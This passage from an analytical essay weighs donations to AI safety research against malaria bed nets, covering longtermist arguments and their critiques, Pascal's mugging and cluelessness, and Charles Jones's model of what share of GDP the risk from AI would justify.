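Neither sceptics nor advocates can show whether research meets this standard. To detect a fall of 1 in 41,000 (about 0.0024 percentage points) in a risk of 1 percent, an experimenter would have to compare more than a hundred million worlds that got the research with as many that didn't. Forecasts are also too imprecise. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster differed by 2.6 percentage points on the risk of extinction, which is about a thousand times as large as the fall. The research could also raise the risk by the same small amount without anyone noticing.

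The calculation is still useful because it shows that a donor can favour AI research without any theory about future generations. A forum post, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, makes this point to people who see little or no value in creating more happy people. Extinction would still mean 7.6 billion premature deaths (the world's population when the post was written), so even fairly small reductions in the risk could be highly cost-effective. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism.

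But if only living people count, extinction is no worse than any other catastrophe that kills as many of them. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* applies the same arithmetic to nuclear war. It assumes a 40 percent chance of such a war within a century, 5 billion deaths, and a price of $25 billion for removing 1 percent of the risk, which comes to $1,250 per life. The $25 billion is a guess borrowed from work on biological risks, so the result is very rough. Still, a donor who counts only living people should compare AI research with work on nuclear war as well as with bed nets, even though a nuclear war would probably leave survivors to rebuild.

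### Adding everyone who might live later

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now, and strong longtermism is the view that they matter most. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong form in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) by comparing bed nets with several ways of protecting the future.

Greaves and MacAskill begin with the number of people who may yet live. If humanity lasts a million years, with ten billion lives per century, there will be a hundred trillion (10¹⁴). They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, because people might settle other planets or create conscious software. Such an estimate averages over possible futures, weighted by their probability, so the largest scenarios dominate it. A 0.01 percent chance that ordinary human beings fill the Milky Way to capacity would alone add 10³² lives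 to the average.

These numbers matter only if the effects of some present choices last. Greaves and MacAskill argue that some states of the world do. If humanity dies out, it won't evolve again. A machine that took power, or a dictator with an AI police force, might keep it as long as civilisation existed. If research changes which of these states the world ends up in, its effect lasts too.

For AI, they assume that the chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century is at least 0.1 percent, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that the $1 billion would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. The table shows their estimates of the lives saved per $100.

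| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Detecting asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bed nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate of the lives at stake, only AI safety beats bed nets. The most cautious version of Greaves and MacAskill's argument therefore depends on their AI figures, the least certain in their comparison. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for these figures, which rest on expert surveys and their own judgement.

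If we count only people alive today, the paper's AI figures imply that cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 would save an expected 82,000 of 8.2 billion people, at about $12,000 each. Bed nets would be the better buy if they saved a life for $5,000, but not if they took $15,000. A donor who accepts these figures, which the paper calls highly conservative, and puts the price of nets near $5,000 per life would therefore have to count future people to justify funding the research. She would not have to count them if the research cut the risk by ten times as much.

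The essay *Against longtermism* objects that people can adjust such numbers to take money away from any cause. It quotes an earlier draft of the paper, in which $10,000 for AI safety was worth 100,000 lives because 10¹⁵ people were still to come. The paper's main estimate of future people in 2021 was a billion times larger, so the value of the same $10,000 also grew a billionfold, although the paper assumed the research would achieve exactly as much as before. Greaves and MacAskill can correctly reply that AI safety beats bed nets on either number, but then the larger number only makes their case seem overwhelming.

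The argument also requires that welfare in the far future count as much as welfare today. Suppose 100 million people are born every year forever, but each year of delay reduces the weight of a life by 1 percent. The whole future then counts for only 10 billion lives, not much more than the present population. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting because it seems arbitrary to care less about people just because they are born later.

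Some people deny that it is bad for happy people never to be born. On that view, the future lives that extinction would prevent may be no loss. Greaves and MacAskill point out that AI differs from asteroids in this respect, because machines or dictators that took control might rule an enormous population. Those people, or conscious machines, would exist with or without safety research, which could make their lives better.

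One part of the paper supports broad study in particular. Even if no existing way of helping the far future does more good than bed nets, research to find a better way might, provided that later governments or donors act on the results. This doesn't justify every project meant to help the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney think that at present levels of spending, the standard argument supports only a small set of interventions.

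### Why a dangerous future is worth less

People who worry about existential catastrophe often say both that the risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first claim undermines the second. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't last long even if it survives this one.

He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Every century has the same value *v*, humanity faces the same risk *r* in each, and every catastrophe means extinction. The expected value of the future is then

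*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk is 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth as much as four centuries, and if the risk is 0.1 percent, it is worth as much as 999.

Suppose that $1 billion of research cuts this century's risk by 1 in 100,000 but doesn't reduce later risks, and that each century contains ten billion lives.

| Risk in every century | Value of surviving this century | Lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
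|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 500,000 | $2,000 |
| 2% | 50 centuries | 5 million | $200 |
| 0.2% | 500 centuries | 50 million | $20 |

With 10¹⁴ future people, the same research would have saved a life for $1, making it 5,000 times as cost-effective as nets at $5,000 per life. In the first row, it is only 2.5 times as cost-effective, so nets would save more lives per dollar if the research achieved a third of what is assumed.

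In Ord's model, a higher risk doesn't lower the value of research if the research removes a fixed share of the danger instead of a fixed amount. There is more risk to remove but less future to save, and these effects cancel exactly. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of the value of a century, whatever the risk was. If $1 billion removed 1 percent of all existential risk this century, it would save 100 million lives at $10 each, which is far cheaper than nets, though the benefit isn't astronomical. The model therefore doesn't by itself favour nets. But it does imply that reducing this century's risk is worth at most the value of one century, so donors have to ask what the research can achieve instead of relying on the size of the future.

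Thorstad tries several ways of raising this ceiling. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half the present century. If the tenth is worth a hundred times as much as the first, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century to come gains only five-ninths of the present century's value.

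The value would still be astronomical under the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000 centuries. That value falls to about 400 if the perilous period lasts five centuries, and to about 140 if it lasts ten. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. Some advocates hope that a trustworthy superintelligence would protect humanity from all later dangers, but the case for funding then depends on another speculative claim about AI.

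His critics reply that a donor needn't be confident in the hypothesis. If she gives it one chance in ten, with the perils ending this century, and otherwise expects a 20 percent risk forever, survival is still worth more than 100 centuries on average. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that it would be overconfident to treat very long survival as extremely improbable. A constant risk might also be much lower than the 0.1 percent a year that some economists have used, perhaps 0.01 percent. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should expect humanity to last 1,000 years under the first and 10,000 under the second, or 5,500 on average, the same as under a constant risk of 0.018 percent a year.

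In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that calculations of this kind often contain three mistakes, which concern cumulative risk, background risk and population. He argues that correcting them substantially lowers the value of prevention, perhaps by enough to threaten the case for it.

The risk of extinction accumulates over time. To have even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity must keep the average risk below about 1 in 700,000 per century. Anyone who claims that a project would slightly raise the chance of surviving that long is therefore claiming that it would help keep the risk extremely low for ten million centuries.

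Preventing an AI catastrophe saves a million years of human history only if no other danger ends it sooner. If these other dangers, called background risk, add up to a 0.1 percent chance per century, humanity can expect about 1,000 more centuries instead of 10,000, and the earlier table's estimate of 100 lives saved per $100 spent on AI safety falls to about 10.

Fertility is already too low to maintain the population in many rich and middle-income countries, but many estimates of future population assume that people will multiply until they fill whatever space they have.

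### Whether humanity would recover from a smaller disaster

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between them was greater than the difference between the first catastrophe and none, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept the ethics of this argument but question whether the population would recover.

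The answer depends on how many children the survivors have. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster there is more land for each person, so people can support larger families until their numbers return to the old limit. In a second model, social norms determine family size, so a population that loses half its people stays half as large as it would otherwise have been.

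In the third model, by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, wages rise when workers are scarce, so parents can afford more children but lose more pay by taking time to raise them. With standard assumptions, Alexandrie and Eden find that a disaster killing more than about 13 percent of people eventually reduces the population by a larger percentage than it killed. They warn against relying on the exact figures.

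The population is even less likely to recover if the disaster destroys factories and farms as well as people. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of all capital. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages stay the same. In the economic models, family size then stays the same, and the loss of population is permanent.

Most economists consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern fertility, though it might become relevant again if machines used up all the available energy and land. If the other models are right, there are ways to increase the number of future people besides preventing extinction, and saving a child from malaria may be one of them.

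Alexandrie and Eden imagine spending $5,000 on nets for each life saved and giving each survivor $40,000 of capital, roughly the world average, for a total of $45,000. If this raises the population permanently and 10²⁴ people are still to come, each $100 adds 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives. This is over 1,000 times the figure for preventing pandemics. It is about a quarter of Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety, which Alexandrie and Eden don't mention, but both estimates are too rough for a fourfold difference to mean much.

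The package is an odd form of charity, since nearly nine-tenths of the money goes to capital. The calculation also assumes that the economics of family size will never change while humanity exists, which the paper calls questionable. The calculation is more useful as a warning about long-run estimates than as a plan, because it shows that the same 10²⁴ future people can be used to argue for helping poor families.

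Another objection is that donors can't buy protection against disasters of only one size. As *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* points out, money for pandemic preparedness makes mild outbreaks, severe ones and extinction all less likely. This makes it harder to show that preventing extinction is best, but it is equally hard to show that something else is better.

The main limitation for AI is that Alexandrie and Eden consider the number of people but not how well they live. They give a donor no reason to worry less about machines permanently ruling a large population.

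### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The largest figures in these arguments come from scenarios that will probably never happen. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) uses a fictional dialogue to show what can go wrong when people base decisions on such scenarios. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, eventually claiming magical powers and promising 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. Suppose Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and gives the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of telling the truth. The expected gain is 100 days, so Pascal should apparently hand over the wallet.

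*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible claims about the long-term future. A stranger in a pub wants a free pint, and his argument relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect the future of humanity.

Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it prefers some extremely small chance of a large enough benefit to any certain but modest one. Most people think this is absurd. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one.

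It is hard to avoid fanaticism without accepting something that seems just as absurd. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed this with a series of gambles. Suppose a donor can save 1,000 people for certain. She can then reduce the chance of success by 1 percent of its current value and multiply the number of people by ten, as many times as she likes. Each change looks like an improvement, but after 3,000 changes, the chance of success is less than 1 in 10 trillion. If she accepts every change and prefers the last gamble to the first, she is a fanatic. If she refuses one of the changes however many people it could save, she must think that no benefit can make up for a slightly lower chance. If she accepts every change but prefers the first gamble to the last, her preferences are circular.

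Hayden Wilkinson accepted fanaticism in his paper *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) because he thought rejecting it had worse consequences. A donor who rejects it may have to change her choice because of facts that she can't affect and that seem irrelevant, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

A simpler proposal is to ignore any chance below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which he thought was about the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed about 1 in 2 quadrillion. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and $10,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance. Donors would ignore both chances if they used Buffon's threshold, but not if they used Monton's.

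Any threshold can also lead to different conclusions depending on whether one funder or many pay for the same work. If the threshold is one in a million, a government should take the $1 billion programme seriously, but none of the 100,000 people who could each give $10,000 towards it should do so, even though the programme would achieve the same either way.

Pascal might do better to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to the dialogue, has a friend give him this advice and examines how far it helps. Karnofsky similarly advises pulling rough estimates towards a prior. As the mugger raises his offer, Pascal has more reason to suspect that the mugger is inventing it, so its expected value need not rise.

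### One donation and one vote

The chance that AI causes a catastrophe is much larger than the chance that one donation prevents it. A donor might put the first at 1 percent and the second at 1 in 10 billion. People who call donating a Pascal's mugging usually mean the chance that a donation prevents the catastrophe, while those who reply that the danger is far too likely for that usually mean the chance of the catastrophe itself.

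Donating to research resembles buying house insurance only in that both respond to a possible disaster. An insurer pays whenever the house burns down, but most donations to research would make no difference even if the catastrophe came.

Voting is a closer comparison. *Pascal's mugging*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the case for working on these causes doesn't differ fundamentally from the case for voting. Statisticians have put the average chance of casting the deciding vote in an American presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. If the better candidate would make 330 million people better off by $100 each, the expected benefit of a vote is $550. That is a good return on an hour, and few people would call it fanatical to vote on such a small chance.

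A $10,000 donation's chance of success is about 170 times smaller than a vote's. More importantly, people can estimate how often elections are close because there have been many of them, but nobody has seen a transition to superintelligence. The comparison with voting shows that a small chance of success is no reason to refuse to donate, but not that the donor has estimated that chance correctly.

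Greaves and MacAskill find the case clearer for society than for an individual. They note that people wear seat belts and cycle helmets to reduce dangers of about one in a million, roughly the risk of dying in 500 miles of driving or 35 miles of cycling. The chance that $1 billion of AI safety work makes a difference, one in 100,000, is well above that. But they know of hardly any ordinary decision that depends on a chance as small as the individual donor's, one in 10 billion. They still think the donor should trust the judgement about society, since people have poor intuitions about very small numbers.

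Buying nets also involves small chances, since a single $5 net has about one chance in 1,000 of saving a life. But the successes are largely independent, so two million nets will almost certainly save many people, probably around 2,000. By contrast, a hundred thousand donations of $10,000 to AI research still have, together, a 99.999 percent chance of making no difference to whether the catastrophe happens.

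Some donors dislike relying on such a small chance and prefer to know that they have helped somebody. Greaves and MacAskill answer that an altruist who dislikes risk should worry about what happens to the world, not about whether her own gift made the difference. By that standard the research looks like the cautious choice, because it makes the worst outcome less likely. This is a good reply to a donor who mainly wants to feel effective, but it doesn't help one who thinks the figure of 1 in 100,000 is itself no better than a guess.

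Whether AI risk is a Pascalian case therefore depends on which argument the donor uses. The mugger's offer works only because the prize is so large, and he can always make it larger. The calculation for living people isn't a mugging, because the number of lives is fixed and the result can count against the research. If $1 billion removes 1 percent of a 1 percent danger, it saves a life for about $1,200. If it removes 0.1 percent of a 0.1 percent danger, saving a life costs about $120,000. The argument from 10²⁴ future people is much closer to a mugging, because most of its force comes from the remote chance of filling the galaxy. A donor can reject that argument and still fund AI research, but then she has to believe that the research works fairly well.

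### Whether anyone can foresee the long run

Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. He might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably never have thought of trying to make the scientific revolution happen sooner. People today who try to help the distant future may be missing something equally important.

Philosophers call this kind of problem cluelessness. Hilary Greaves's paper *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes a simple form from a more serious, complex one. Simple cluelessness applies even to a trip to the shops, which can affect which people meet and which children are born, with huge and unknowable consequences over the centuries. But there is no reason to think that going is more likely than staying at home to have good consequences of this kind, so they cancel out in expectation. Complex cluelessness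 arises when there are good reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no sensible way to weigh them.

Bed nets raise this problem. A saved child may become a productive adult and have children, though parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. A larger population may produce more inventions, but also more pollution and greater demand for scarce land. GiveWell counts some of the effects on later income but leaves out most other effects. If Alexandrie and Eden are right that some changes in population last indefinitely, the missing effects could be far larger than the benefits it counts.

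Andreas Mogensen took this further in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). If a donor can't reasonably settle on exact probabilities for long-run effects and has to use a range, malaria nets may have higher expected value than another charity under some probabilities in the range and lower under others. This may be true even when the other charity is one that most effective altruists would dismiss. Mogensen's example was the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The donor may be unable to say that saving lives from malaria does more good overall.

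So a donor can't escape cluelessness by choosing the proven intervention. Trials measure what nets do to malaria over the next few years, but not whether the world will be better for it in 500 years. AI research has an advantage here because its purpose is to affect the far future, whereas nets affect it by accident. Greaves and MacAskill think research meant to make AI safer is more likely to succeed than to backfire, though they list cluelessness among the weakest points in their case. The dispute over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shows that people can disagree for years about whether money spent on safety did more good than harm.

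Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we seem to be largely or completely ignorant of the net value of a long future. If such a future would contain more suffering than happiness, preventing extinction could do harm. This objection applies less to work on preventing a cruel and permanent government, because that work aims to make the future better whether or not the future is good overall.

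A donor may reasonably ignore effects that she can't begin to estimate, but she has to apply the same rule to AI research and bed nets. If she leaves out the distant future when she assesses AI research, she can't also credit bed nets with economic growth over the next thousand years. And if she counts the 10²⁴ people whom safe AI might make possible, she should also count the effects that a saved child's descendants might have on those people.

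## What share of world product the danger would justify

Andrew Critch appealed to a sense of proportion when he suggested 0.1 or 1 percent. Economists can calculate a figure using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments pay to avert one expected death. They infer this value from what people or governments pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 in pay for a job with a 1 in 10,000 lower chance of death, together they pay $10 million to avert one expected death. American agencies use roughly that figure to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

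In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same price to AI. Someone whose life is worth $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying. That is more than a year's output per American, about $85,000, but it protects the roughly 40 years a typical person has left. If the danger lies somewhere in the next two decades, the payment comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of GDP. Jones puts it at 5 percent. This calculation leaves out future generations.

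This is the most people would pay to remove the whole 1 percent risk. If the money removed only a tenth of that risk, they would pay at most about 0.6 percent of GDP a year, and would prefer to pay less. The best amount depends on how far each extra dollar lowers the risk.

### The model

Jones imagines a planner acting for one typical person, who has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing the danger. The catastrophe either happens once, at the end of a period of about ten years, or never happens. AI arrives in any case, and the planner can't change when. The planner maximises

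*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction after spending *x*, and *V* is the value of remaining life if the catastrophe doesn't happen. The factor *β* discounts that later life by 1 percent a year.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done as consumption:

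*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*

The left side is the satisfaction lost with one dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of what it protects. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the danger, the same condition becomes

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life ÷ consumption)

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. He puts the risk at 1 percent and the last ratio at 180, because $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 1.8 percent. In slides for a July 2025 meeting, Jones made the effectiveness ten times higher and the risk ten times lower, which again gave 1.8 percent.

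To go further he needs a curve that links spending to risk, and he chooses

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

Without any spending, the risk is *δ*₀. Unlimited spending would remove a fraction *φ* of it. The number *α* determines how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises, and Jones sets it based on the fraction of that part that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable part. That spending therefore lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and spending the same amount again lowers it to 0.625 percent.

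With these values, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. If the period of danger lasts 20 years, the share falls to 10.2 percent a year. He also tries counting one future generation as large as the present one, valuing each member's life at twice that of a living American because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. This triples the value of what the catastrophe would destroy and raises the share to 29.5 percent.

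Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values because nobody knows the right ones. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the fraction of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The justified spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Including a future generation raised the average to 18.4 percent, and allowing risks of up to 10 percent raised it to 20.7 percent.

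### Counting all ten years of the cost

These shares are too high even on the paper's own assumptions. Jones calculates that the typical person would give up at most 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk, or 6 percent a year over ten years. Yet in the baseline, the same person spends 15.8 percent a year to remove two-thirds of it. Ten years of this spending comes to about $134,000 per person, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

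The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but weighs only one year's lost consumption against the value of life. Counting all ten years makes the spending ten times as expensive, which has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. Jones notes that his model gives zero when the risk is 0.1 percent, so the corrected model gives zero when the risk is 1 percent.

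| Case | Share of GDP a year in the paper | Share with all ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | about 2.7% |

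Most of the 10 million runs would also give zero. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4 percent. The best share is 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent at 10 percent. The disputed size of the danger therefore matters much more than it seems to in the paper. The figures come from the March 2025 draft, but Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, still reported an average of slightly more than 8 percent.

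The rough calculation of 5 percent a year still holds because it spreads the payment over two decades, but it is still an upper limit. The 1.8 percent figure falls to 0.18 percent a year if the spending lasts ten years.

A result from computer security sets a lower limit. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of an expected loss on preventing it. Jones's curve also satisfies this limit. In his baseline the removable loss is worth 6 percent of GDP a year, so even the most effective research imaginable would justify spending only about 2.2 percent of GDP a year.

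### How much the first billions buy

The correction doesn't show that society should spend nothing, because the baseline also relies on a guess, unsupported by any study, that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Jones ended his slides by asking what evidence there is that such spending works.

Jones's baseline guess is very pessimistic about the first dollars spent. In it, spending 1 percent of American GDP once, about $310 billion, lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.9965 percent. Among 340 million Americans, this saves about 12,000 lives in expectation, at $26 million each, which is too expensive to pass the government's test. Greaves and MacAskill assumed instead that $1 billion would remove at least 1 percent of the danger. Applied to the same risk, that would save 34,000 Americans in expectation, for less than $30,000 each. On their assumption, early spending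 is almost 900 times as effective per dollar as in Jones's baseline.

Early money probably buys more than later money, since people can fund the best projects first. Suppose the danger is 1 percent, and each doubling of total spending removes another hundredth of that original danger. Each doubling then saves 34,000 American lives, worth $340 billion at the official value of a life. Spending should keep growing until the next doubling would cost more than that, which puts the best total at around $500 billion. Over ten years, that is $50 billion a year, or 0.16 percent of GDP. If the danger is 10 percent, the best share is ten times as large.

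The same method can therefore justify spending nothing, a sixth of a percent of world product, or more than a percent. These answers differ mostly because of different assumptions about the shape of the curve, and nobody has data on that shape.

### From American output to world product

Applying these shares to the whole world requires knowing how people elsewhere value a life relative to their income. If people in a country earn $2,000 a year and value a statistical life at 118 times that, roughly the American ratio, avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth the same share of output as in the United States, nearly 6 percent a year over two decades. If they value a life at only 50 times their income, the share is 2.5 percent.

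Ratios are probably lower in poor countries, because people who spend most of their income on food and shelter can spare less of it for safety. The formula for satisfaction in Jones's model, a constant minus 1/*c*, also gives lower ratios for poorer people. With his settings, and ignoring the discount, a year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption to an average American but only 1.75 to someone who consumes half as much. Below about $10,000 a year the value becomes negative, which is absurd, since people on such incomes want to live. The formula was meant for Americans and can't be used to calculate a share for the whole world.

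Using the American price everywhere doesn't work either. At $10 million per life, the world's 8.2 billion people would together pay $820 trillion to avoid a 1 percent risk. That is about seven years of world product, and most people couldn't pay their share. This doesn't mean poor people's lives matter less. The price measures how much people can give up for safety, so governments can use it to decide what to charge their citizens, but not whose lives are most worth saving.

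In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) accepts its main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger. She notes that Jones doesn't say who would pay, and suggests that each national government could spend on behalf of its own citizens, in proportion to GDP. That would divide the bill sensibly, but a government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will spend too little, because a method that makes AI safer protects people in every country. Each government also gains from what the others spend, so it has a reason to wait for them.

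Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shares the cost. The best share of world product to spend could therefore be higher than the total that governments would choose separately, even though poor countries would contribute a smaller share of their income.

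### Covid and asteroids

Jones supports his large numbers by pointing to the pandemic. Covid killed about 0.3 percent of people, and the United States lost about 4 percent of a year's GDP as people avoided infection. If society gave up that much in response to a 0.3 percent risk, he argues, it should be willing to spend a comparable amount on the danger from AI, which many experts think is at least as large.

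But most of the loss came in one year, while the AI spending would continue for ten or twenty. At the same rate, a 1 percent risk would justify spending 13 percent of a single year's GDP, or about 0.7 percent a year for two decades. Jones admits there is little reason to think the 4 percent was the right amount, and no one chose it as a budget. Much of the loss came from millions of private decisions, as people stayed at home because they could see others falling ill.

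He also cites an earlier paper he co-wrote, which found that society should have been willing to give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44 percent. People gave up about a seventh of that. They may have underreacted, or the official price of a life may exceed what people will pay when the total is very large.

Government spending on asteroid defense points the same way. In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans describes how Chevalier used what society pays to guard against impacts to estimate the value of a life at about $750,000. With that value, Jones's rough calculation gives $375 a year per American, or 0.4 percent of GDP. The comparison is useful because asteroids, like AI, are an unfamiliar danger that could kill everyone. But the spending may show only that governments neglect asteroids. Voters can't notice a disaster that didn't happen,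 so politicians get little credit for preventing one.

### How quickly a field could spend the money

None of these calculations includes a limit on how quickly spending can grow. At $500,000 a year for each researcher, including equipment and computing, $310 billion would employ 620,000 people. Far fewer people could do useful work on AI safety, and training more takes years. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts world spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million (an "OOM", or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). Spending would have to double nearly twelve times to reach $310 billion. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in 2036, after Jones's ten-year period had ended.

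Medical research has grown too fast before. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. Universities hired staff and built laboratories, and when the growth stopped, many researchers found it harder to win a grant than before the increase. This happened in a field that already had a large budget and thousands of trained people. A much faster expansion of AI safety would probably waste more, or pay people to relabel work they were already doing.

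Funders can buy computing power faster than they can train people. A planner who expects AI systems to do much of the safety research might therefore spend little now and much more in a few years, whereas Jones's model keeps the share constant for the whole period.

### What slowing AI would cost

Gans objects that the only known way to reduce the danger from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, which he thinks won't happen because AI is too valuable. He overstates the case, since companies do test their models and monitor their agents. But if slowing AI down is the main remedy, reducing the danger means giving up the benefits AI would otherwise have brought, and Jones's model leaves out that loss.

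In separate slides, Jones considers AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. People who care a lot about getting richer (those with logarithmic utility) would accept a chance of up to 33 percent. People whose satisfaction levels off faster as they become richer would accept 2 percent at most, because they value extra wealth much less than staying alive. If AI also halved death rates, even these cautious people would accept a 25 percent chance.

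His second result favours spending on research over delay. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. Postponing it by one year would leave income about 7 percent lower in each later year for as long as the faster growth lasted, and some people would die of diseases it could have cured. A research programme that costs 1 percent of GDP is much cheaper, if it works. If it works only with a delay, the planner has to add the losses from delay to the programme's cost. That makes a large programme harder to justify when the risk is low, but easier when the risk is high, because people killed by AI would receive none of its later benefits.

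### Shares that others have proposed

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a list of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the whole list would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest official value. Discounting that sum at 7 percent a year for ten years, as the strictest official rule requires, leaves $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. With a fall of 0.5 points, which they consider a better estimate, the benefits are over five times the cost.

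The fall of 0.1 percentage points is their judgement. They defend it by imagining a large collection of worlds like ours and asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment makes the claim easier to think about but isn't evidence for it.

They budget up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, or about 0.003 percent of GDP a year, compared with 0.13 percent for the full list. On their strictest assumptions, the AI work pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000. They also expect returns to fall steeply. For example, if safer laboratories would halve the chance that an engineered disease escapes, and early detection would halve the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe, the second measure removes only half as much risk once the first is in place. Governments could therefore get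 most of the available safety without spending whole percentage points of GDP.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should not use the longtermist argument to set their budgets. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, as that argument holds, a government should cut pensions, medicine and parks to buy tiny reductions in risk, and voters would throw it out. They think governments should fund projects that mainly help later generations only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. An average of $5 a year per American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for large refuges where survivors could start rebuilding after a catastrophe.

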